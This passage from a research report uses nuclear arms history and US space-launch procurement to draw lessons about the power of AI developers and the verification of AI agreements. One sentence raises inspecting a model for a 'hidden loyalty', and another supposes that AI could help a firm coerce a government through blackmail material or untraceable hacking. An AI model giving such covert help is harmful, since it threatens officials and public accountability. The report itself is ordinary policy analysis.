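Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The most public calls came only after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested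 in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews' speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

Military weakness made these proposals unattractive. American war plans assumed that Allied troops would retreat from continental Europe to Britain and the Suez area. Bombers would then slowly wear down Soviet industry while the United States raised an army to retake the continent. As Avey puts it, the Americans would in essence have been replaying the Second World War, and atomic bombing alone would not have won it. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war for similar reasons and added that many Americans would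 find a surprise attack repugnant.

The Soviet test of August 1949 also came earlier than most intelligence and military planners had expected, Zaidi and Dafoe report. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading scientific administrators, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Advocates of an early attack thus had to persuade a president who thought he had more time and had too few bombs to be confident of winning. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by the time the United States had several hundred.

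### Who controlled the bombs

No foreign power could have stopped Truman from ordering an atomic attack during those years, so domestic checks mattered more than usual. At first these checks were very weak. The army's order of July 1945 let commanders drop further bombs on Japan as soon as the bombs were ready. On 10 August, after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission.

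Congress then argued over who should run the programme in peacetime. A bill with military backing appeared in October 1945. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and his became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission and put nuclear weapons under civilian control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government also came to own all the country's bomb material, so the contractors that ran the plants never owned what they produced.

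The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took custody of the bombs from the military in January 1947, so an officer who wanted to start a war with them would have needed civilians to hand them over. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes the struggle over custody in 1948. The armed forces asked for the weapons during the Berlin crisis, and Truman refused. In September he approved a policy that told the military to be ready to use atomic weapons but left the decision to him. The military first regained custody of atomic weapons in 1951, during the Korean War.

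These arrangements restrained the military far more than they restrained the president. Truman appointed the commissioners, commanded the armed forces and decided alone whether to use the bomb. Congress could refuse money and hold hearings, but no law required anyone else to agree to an attack. Separating the people who hold a weapon from the people who would use it is a safeguard, but it fails if both groups answer to the same person. Critics of a merged AI project worry about the same weakness.

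Secrecy weakened Congress further. In a 1949 speech, McMahon asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew, and he thought the question was central to democratic government. Legislators could hardly judge whether the country needed more bombs, or whether a threat was a bluff, without knowing how many it had. Hewlett and Duncan, writing in 1972, had seen all the numbers but still had to leave them out of their account of the arguments over how many weapons to build.

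Secrecy had a purpose, since an enemy who knew how small the arsenal was might have been bolder. But it hid more from Congress than from Stalin, whose agents had penetrated the programme. AI developers now give similar reasons for keeping internal results from the public, and a government that accepts those reasons should at least make sure its legislators can see the evidence.

### Does nuclear superiority bring leverage?

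One monopoly can't show how much a lead usually helps, so political scientists have compared many disputes. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, highlights two studies from the same January 2013 journal issue that seemed to disagree. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence, which means forcing an opponent to change its behavior. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, by Matthew Kroenig, concluded that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann expanded their work into the book that Perkovich reviews, adding a second dataset, on territorial disputes.

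| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, threats | 210 demands backed by military threats, 1918–2001 | Success rates and regressions | Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, others 32% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, territory | 348 territorial disputes, 1919–1995 | Success rates and regressions | Nuclear states won concessions at a rate of 35%, others 36% |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, 1945–2001 | Regressions on which side achieved its aims | The side with more weapons was more likely to prevail |

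The closest comparison to the American monopoly comes from Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear states' threats against opponents without nuclear weapons succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% for threats by states without nuclear weapons. The difference does not show that a monopoly makes threats less likely to succeed, because the regressions found no significant effect either way.

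The 20% success rate for nuclear states is based on only ten successes, which implies about 50 attempts. Three of the ten are the same event, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France, which made Serbia withdraw heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. If that counts as one attempt, the rate falls to about 17%. Other successes, such as restoring Haiti's president in 1994, had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

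Kroenig starts from a theory of brinkmanship, in which two opponents keep raising the risk of nuclear war until one backs down. The side with more weapons would suffer less in such a war, so it can accept a greater risk. His main sample includes only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so it excludes the monopoly years.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of winning. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only when a state makes another comply with a demand without using force. In Kroenig's data, a state can also win by keeping what it has. The United States prevailed in the later Berlin crises by staying in West Berlin. That supports Kroenig's case, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count those crises as failed Soviet threats. If nuclear superiority helps mainly with deterrence, both sets of results could be right.

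Both studies also look only at disputes that became serious. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that each side has largely neglected this problem. Suppose that out of 100 weaker countries, 60 give way quietly because they fear a nuclear power's weapons. The other 40 are unusually determined, and only 8 of them comply after an open threat. The recorded success rate would be 20%, although the weapons had worked 68 times out of 100. (The numbers are invented.)

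Downes and Glaser therefore separate crises that the target could have avoided from threats that surprised it. When both sides choose to enter a crisis, they have already taken the weapons into account, so the balance of forces does not predict who will win. The balance should matter more after a surprise, because the target had no chance to stay out. One of their two detailed cases is Japan in 1945, which did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until it was used.

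*Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of crises between nuclear powers, also gives nuclear superiority a limited role. It argues that a state can coerce a rival with conventional forces if it can win a small victory without provoking escalation and could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Superiority mostly helps a state that has weak conventional forces and is resisting another state's demand. The United States was in roughly that position in Berlin, although the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb.

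### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI is that the American lead helped more with resisting demands than with imposing them. A company that refuses a government's request is resisting a demand, and it may succeed if officials fear losing its technology. To change a government's policy or seize power, it would have to impose its own demands, which is much harder judging by the nuclear record. A company also lacks the army and territory that the United States had.

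AI could remove some of these obstacles, though. A capable system could find compromising information about one minister or disable one network, giving its user options between doing nothing and destroying a city. It could also act without revealing who was responsible, which would reduce the user's fear of retaliation and public outrage. And a company might keep its lead secret. A government would then be closer to Japan in 1945 than to the Soviet Union in 1948, because it could not avoid a confrontation over a capability it didn't know existed.

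Having the best technology does not guarantee being able to use it. In 1947 the United States knew how to build an atomic bomb but had hardly any, and too few trained people to assemble them. A developer with a highly capable model would likewise need factories to turn the model's designs into weapons. Software avoids this delay, because a company can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as it has the computing capacity. The nuclear comparison is therefore more reassuring about an army of drones than about hacking.

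The largest political difference between the atomic bomb and AI is who owns them. Congress could pass the Atomic Energy Act because the government already owned the bombs, and the contractors had no stockpile of their own to bargain with. Zaidi and Dafoe list private control first among the ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. A legislature that wanted civilian custody of the most powerful AI models would have to take them from companies that had built them with their own money, and it might need those companies' help to run them.

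An atomic lead also stops being useful beyond a certain point, because extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent of this limit for AI. The United States went from 2 bombs to 170 during its monopoly, but they did not speed up American physics or slow down Soviet physics. Stalin's scientists, with help from spies, ended the monopoly in four years.

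An AI developer could widen its lead by automating its research. If this made its progress nine times faster, a competitor without automated research would fall another 32 years' worth of progress behind in four years, the time the Soviet Union took to catch up. The competitor could avoid this only by automating its own research or stealing the leader's models. Theft would close the gap faster than it did in the 1940s, because a stolen model would be a finished product, whereas Stalin's spies brought him plans for a bomb that his engineers still had to build.

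## The US–Soviet missile race and the arms limits of 1972

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and over the next twenty years it built a missile force roughly as strong as the American one. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit some of their weapons. Their arms race is the best-documented race between close competitors in a dangerous technology, and there was no higher government that could make either country stop.

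### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs earlier and faster than the United States, a supposed lead they called the missile gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) attributes the belief to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive announcements and the real success of the tests.

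The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history. The agency had little other evidence, and as late as February 1960 it had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites.

A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. Even so, the estimate that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 projected a large Soviet force.

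| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers expected by the Air Force | Launchers expected by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, while the Army and Navy preferred the lowest estimates of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force operated America's own ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more funding. But Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, insisted in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had offered its estimate in good faith.

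Spy planes and then satellites settled the matter. In September 1961 the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian, cut the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented again and put the number at about 50. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and wait for a smaller model. But the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe, so Soviet missiles endangered America's allies much more than American cities.

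By Bird and Bird's count, the scare had already led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. John F. Kennedy had also used the missile gap in his 1960 election campaign. McNamara recalled telling reporters soon afterwards that there was a gap, but in America's favour. The reporters rushed to file the story, and Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun.

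The United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBM launchers and another 656 missile launchers on submarines. McNamara explained why in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967). In 1961, he said, he had no evidence that the Soviets planned to build as many missiles as they could, but they had the factories to do it. Since American missiles took years to build, he prepared for the worst plausible case. He said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

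In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes fewer precautions when it knows a rival is close. American planners sped up because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could make its competitors speed up in the same way.

### The Soviet Union catches up

By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 working ICBM launchers, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian. By 1972 it had 1,618 built or under construction and had overtaken the United States.

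McNamara thought the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, because Soviet planners could reasonably fear that a much larger American force might destroy theirs in a surprise attack. They had also learned what it was like to confront a stronger opponent in October 1962, when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba under American pressure. The United States had begun an unnecessary build-up in response to Soviet missiles that did not exist, and this helped to produce a large Soviet force.

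In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the number and characteristics of their long-range nuclear bombers and missiles. The United States was then several times stronger, so the freeze would have made its lead permanent, and the Soviet Union refused. By the end of the decade either country could have destroyed the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. In November 1969 the two countries began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

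### What they agreed in 1972

President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, it allowed each country two defended sites, with up to 100 launchers for interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country.

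McNamara had given the reason for limiting missile defences in a 1967 speech, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). If the United States tried to protect its whole territory, the Soviets would build enough extra missiles to cancel the advantage. The 1972 limits were low enough to remove the motive to build more. Even if 200 interceptors each destroyed a warhead, 92% of an attack with 2,500 warheads would get through.

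The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits for each side.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

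Either country could add submarine launchers beyond its 1972 number only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The United States, for instance, could reach 710 submarine launchers by giving up 54 old ICBM launchers (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The agreement therefore limited total launchers to 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or 38% more. It did not cover bombers, and the United States had about three times as many of them as the Soviet Union.

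The treaty, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), also barred both sides from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. The United States wanted this rule because the Soviet Union had much larger missiles, which could carry more warheads.

Neither side admitted inspectors. Satellites photographed the silos and submarines, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). This worked because silos are large, slow to build and fixed in place. A missile on a truck is much harder to find, so the American negotiators wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, but they had to settle for declaring that they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

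### The warheads they left out

Satellite photographs show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, so putting 550 of these missiles in existing silos gave the United States 1,100 more warheads without adding a launcher.

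Both governments had a chance to stop this. In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but required on-site inspection, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The United States had already tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so each offer suited the country that made it. Nixon's government did not want to give up a technology in which it led by several years, and the 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs.

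The Pentagon's reports from the period show what happened to the number of long-range warheads.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 4,000 | about 1,800 |
| 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| 1980 | about 9,200 | about 6,000 |

The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. The United States had 2.3 warheads for every Soviet warhead in 1972, but only about 1.5 in 1980. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief adviser on the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before it arrived.

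MIRVs also made equality less stable. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 70% chance of destroying the silo it hits. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 700 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 300. If every missile carries three, the attacker can send two warheads at every silo using only 667 missiles, which leaves the victim with about 90 missiles and the attacker with 333. The victim could still have retaliated from submarines, so an attack would have been suicidal, but in a crisis each government had more reason to fear for its silos and to fire first.

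### Did equality make the agreements possible?

A country that is far ahead has little reason to give up its lead, and a country that is far behind will not want a treaty that keeps it behind. On this view, the two governments could agree in 1972 because neither could hope to win the race and neither had to accept second place. The earlier failures fit this explanation, since the United States was far ahead when it offered the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the freeze in 1964.

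The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more bombers and over twice as many warheads, so each government could tell its people that it had not fallen behind. Congress was not entirely satisfied and, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

Unequal powers have also signed arms treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to three fifths of the tonnage in large warships that it allowed either Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this, and the limits held until the mid-1930s.

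Brendan Rittenhouse Green reads the agreements differently, noting in *The Revolution that Failed* that the superpowers kept competing while they presented SALT as the end of their old rivalry. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, he argues that American leaders combined competition with treaties designed to give them an advantage. Maurer (2018) is less one-sided in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. He thinks governments usually want arms control to bring fewer weapons, a more stable balance and an advantage over the other side, and that Nixon's government pursued all three in the ABM Treaty.

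The terms of the freeze support Green and Maurer. In 1972 the Soviet Union was building new silos and the United States was not, so the freeze stopped Soviet construction while the United States went on adding warheads. But Soviet leaders would hardly have signed if only the United States had benefited. The ABM Treaty removed their worry about American missile defences, which were technically better than theirs. They also kept more launchers, which they could later fill with MIRVs.

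Green argues more broadly against the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that superiority brings little benefit once both sides can retaliate. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, objects that Green attacks a straw man. A supporter of the theory can accept that both governments kept competing but argue that they wasted their money. The growth in warheads shows that leaders acted as if superiority had some use, but not that they were right. The United States had MIRVs only a few years before the Soviet Union did.

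Parity therefore helps explain why both sides were willing to sign, but competition explains the terms much better than parity does. Neither explains why they restricted launchers rather than, say, factories.

### Why rivals so rarely agree

Arms treaties are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, but often refuses because they may learn things that would help an enemy attack it.

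Their model has one country that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Cheating costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. A success is worth G to the cheat. If the attempt fails, the other country detects it with probability τ. S is the most that the agreement can pay the first country for its honesty, and the country loses this reward if it succeeds or is caught. Leaving aside a small discount for the future, an agreement can hold if

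[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. For example, if λ is 10%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10, the expected gain from cheating is 4. If the other country detects 10% of failed attempts, the expected loss is 1.9 and the agreement collapses. If it detects 50%, the loss is 5.5 and the agreement holds. Better detection can therefore sustain an agreement even if the two countries have not become more equal or more trusting.

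Coe and Vaynman think SALT succeeded after the 1964 freeze had failed because satellites had improved enough for each country to watch the other from outside. But the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of better satellites from the effect of parity. The United States could also count launchers fairly well before 1964. Its September 1961 estimate forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Better satellites were probably necessary for a wide-ranging agreement, but being so far behind gave Moscow another good reason to reject a freeze.

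The theory fits the naval treaties well. Spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction, so Britain, Japan and the United States could limit battleships without inspections. This approach did not work for land and air forces, because a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft and conscripts into military forces. Britain refused inspections that would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

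Refusing weapons inspections can mislead other governments, as it did in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. He obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so the visits could have helped someone kill him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and it contributed to the 2003 war.

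Inspections can sometimes be designed to check compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors had a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a prohibited type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a country is complying, provided that both sides trust it.

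AI developers face a similar dilemma. A rival that examined a model closely enough to find a hidden loyalty might also learn how to copy the model. An outside evaluator could publish only its verdict, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator, as it must already trust METR on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Inspection is easier to enforce on companies than on states, because a court or legislature can order a company to admit inspectors and can punish inspectors who leak. No one had that power over the Soviet Union.

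### Two rivals become three

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), both countries reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits. President Donald Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that, as of December, there were no negotiations with either Russia or China.

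China objects that its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's weapons, estimates that China has about 620 warheads, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. The United States and Russia each have roughly 3,700 to 4,400 stockpiled, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. But China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields by January 2026. Its position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1964, when a freeze would have made a large American lead permanent.

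The stalemate between Washington and Moscow is harder to blame on unequal arsenals, because theirs are about the same size. The two governments also have decades of experience with verification, yet they still let the treaty lapse. Parity may make an agreement easier to reach, but it is not enough to produce one.

A third strong rival also makes parity harder to define. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, warns that what deters Russia may not deter China, and that either could take advantage of a crisis between the United States and the other. Suppose American planners therefore want as many warheads as both countries combined. If Russia has 4,000 and China has 600, the United States needs 4,600. If Russia then insists on matching the United States, it builds 600 more, and the American target rises to 5,200. This cycle can continue indefinitely, even if China stops building.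 Equal numbers can satisfy two countries, but no numbers above zero can satisfy three countries that each want to match the other two combined.

MIRVs make such a race easy to start. Some Americans want to respond to China by putting more warheads on existing missiles, which requires no new silos. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world's military stockpiles already grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, to 9,745.

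Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the talks, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Agreement may still be possible later. Vaynman argues in a new book that the uncertainty after a change of leadership can make rivals more willing to deal, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

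### What near-equality restrained

Each superpower could retaliate after any nuclear attack, and this was the main reason neither attacked the other. Equal numbers mattered less, because a much smaller force can be enough to retaliate. Companies have no comparable ability, so a developer that defied a government would not have to fear destruction by its competitors. Their strength would matter mainly if they helped the government to replace or resist that developer.

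Near-equality helped the superpowers to limit what both could count, and their competition then shifted to what they had not limited. AI developers might do the same. Outsiders can count chips and see large data centres, so a cap on computing power looks like the natural equivalent of the launcher freeze. Better training methods would be the equivalent of MIRVs, because they produce more capability from the same hardware and rivals cannot see them from outside. A limit on computing power could therefore keep several companies equal in computing power while one of them moved far ahead in capability.

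Rivals can also use an agreement to protect themselves from everyone else, and may find this easy even when they cannot agree to restrain one another. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office pointed out that the ABM Treaty let Moscow keep a small missile defence that could not stop an American attack but might work against China, Britain or France. In Shenzhen, the three presidents agreed on no limits for their own weapons, but according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they did agree that state officials should have immunity and that the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, must not abuse its jurisdiction.

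## US space launch: a government with two suppliers, one, and several

Unlike the superpowers, the companies that launch American military satellites are subject to a government, which is also one of their biggest customers. It needs their rockets to launch the satellites that take its spy photographs, carry its messages and guide its weapons. Since the 1990s, the number of companies able to launch these satellites has gone from two to one and then back up, so the history is a rough test of how a second supplier affects a government's power over the first.

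### 2003: a punishment that needed a second supplier

In 1998 the Air Force split its orders for launches on a new generation of rockets, giving 19 to Boeing's Delta IV and seven to Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. Investigators later found that Boeing had held about 25,000 pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition, according to Spaceflight Now's *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket*. Peter Teets, the undersecretary of the Air Force, said Boeing took about four years to hand them all over. According to an Air Force memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing's Misconduct Is Detailed in Memo*, the papers helped Boeing estimate Lockheed's bid to within 2.4%.

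In July 2003 the U.S. Air Force suspended three Boeing business units from new government contracts and moved seven launches to Lockheed. That left Boeing with 12 launches and Lockheed with 14, cutting Boeing's share of the programme from 73% to 46%. Press reports collected by Satellite Today (2003) put Boeing's loss at about $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times called the penalty one of the harshest ever imposed on a defence contractor.

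The Air Force could move launches from Boeing to Lockheed only because Lockheed had a comparable rocket, and even then the switch was slow. Furniss reported at the time that the transfers would not take effect until 2006 and that Lockheed needed a new launch pad. Boeing also won a new launch while suspended. Teets explained in U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* that no other company could meet that mission's requirements. The Air Force did bar Boeing from three other launches in the same round.

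In March 2005 the Air Force ended the suspension. Teets explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* that the country needed two launch systems to be sure of reaching space. The government could take away a third of Boeing's launches, but it could not risk driving Boeing out of the business, because Lockheed would then have been the only supplier.

Competition had also contributed to the offence. Boeing would have had little use for Lockheed's prices if it had not been bidding against Lockheed.

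### 2006: the two suppliers merge

Two months after the suspension ended, Boeing and Lockheed announced they would combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). They were the only two companies selling medium and heavy national security launches to the government, as Kovacic notes in *Competition Policy Retrospective*.

The Pentagon supported the merger. It argued that a single workforce would launch more often and so make fewer mistakes, and judged that this outweighed the harm to competition. The Federal Trade Commission, the competition regulator, approved the deal in October 2006. It set conditions on how ULA treated other satellite makers and launch companies, but did not try to restore the competition between Boeing and Lockheed.

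In *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, Kovacic (2007) objected to treating national security as a separate question. He argued that a merger of defence companies affects security through price, quality and innovation, just as other mergers affect their customers. He did not list the government's ability to punish a contractor, most of which was lost in the merger that created ULA. If investigators had caught ULA in 2007 doing what Boeing did in 1998, the Air Force would have had no other supplier to move the launches to.

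ULA kept flying both the Delta and the Atlas, so the government still had a spare rocket if one design failed, but it no longer had a second company to turn to. The Pentagon got the reliability it wanted, since ULA did not lose a mission until November 2026, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*. No dispute on the scale of the Boeing affair arose during the monopoly, so nobody knows how ULA would have used its position in such a dispute.

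One of the objectors in 2006 was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had launched only one rocket by then and lost it. In *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006), SpaceX urged the FTC to consider the merger's effect on competition. NASA contracts helped the company grow, and in 2014 it sued the Air Force for the right to compete. The Air Force certified its Falcon 9 rocket for national security launches in May 2015, more than eight years after the merger. In 2020 the Pentagon chose ULA and SpaceX to share more than 30 heavy launches, as Strout (2020) reported in *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*.

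### The quarrel of June 2025

SpaceX then overtook ULA. It carried out 85% of American launches in 2025, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). Many of those launches carried the company's own Starlink internet satellites, so the figure overstates its share of military work, but it also led in military launches.

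On 5 June 2025, Musk and President Donald Trump fell out in public over a tax and spending bill. Trump wrote that ending Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save money. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. As Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the secretary of state, Dragon was the only American vessel that could take astronauts to the International Space Station and back. NASA had a contract worth about $5 billion for Dragon flights. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

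The White House told the Pentagon and NASA to collect details of SpaceX's federal contracts, worth about $22 billion, so that it would be ready to retaliate, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, whose report GDN Online carried. On 9 June the agency that manages federal purchasing asked departments for a scorecard on each contract. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reports that the scorecards listed the contract's value and whether a viable competitor existed. Officials decided they could not eliminate most of the contracts, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025).

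The account of the review comes from unnamed officials, and the review's stated purpose was to find waste. Trump might have dropped the matter anyway, since the quarrel was already cooling. But the finding fits the rest of the history. In 2003 the Air Force could name the company that would take over Boeing's launches, whereas the 2025 reviewers mostly could not name a replacement for SpaceX.

SpaceX was also constrained. If it had retired Dragon, it would have lost the NASA contract and given every other government customer a reason to leave. Washington could also withhold new contracts. Reuters reported that Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in a planned missile defence system, which they could do without cancelling any launches.

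### Starlink and the war in Ukraine

Musk had reportedly interfered with a foreign government's plans before. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink to communicate after the Russian invasion. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake. The engineer told colleagues, "We have to do this," and they cut the coverage. Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units lost a system they used for aiming, according to Semafor's summary of the report, *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025).

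SpaceX disputed this. The account of the order comes from three unnamed people, so it is much less certain than the Boeing case, where the Air Force published its findings.

A separate episode near Crimea is less disputed. Musk has said he refused a request to switch Starlink on there for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. He denied switching anything off. When the story came out, Jack Reed, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected in Fortune (2023) that no private citizen "can have the last word" on national security. Other senators asked why Musk, rather than an official, was deciding when Ukraine could use the network.

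Cutting off a service that an army is using in battle, if it happened as Reuters described, goes further than refusing to extend one, and it amounts to pressure if the aim was to change how Ukraine fought. Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to and no authority over a company in California. Its position was close to that of Segal's small country, which loses access to AI models in a quarrel with a foreign firm. Washington had more options, and in 2023 the Pentagon began to buy Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave American officials terms they could enforce.

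### Paying for several launch companies

To reduce its dependence on SpaceX, the American government pays other companies to stay in the launch business. In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over military launches from the Air Force, divided about 54 of its most demanding missions among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin, a newcomer owned by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) gives the expected value of each contract, and Astronomy's *SpaceX, Blue Origin, ULA win Space Force contracts worth up to $13.7B* (2025) gives the approximate number of missions.

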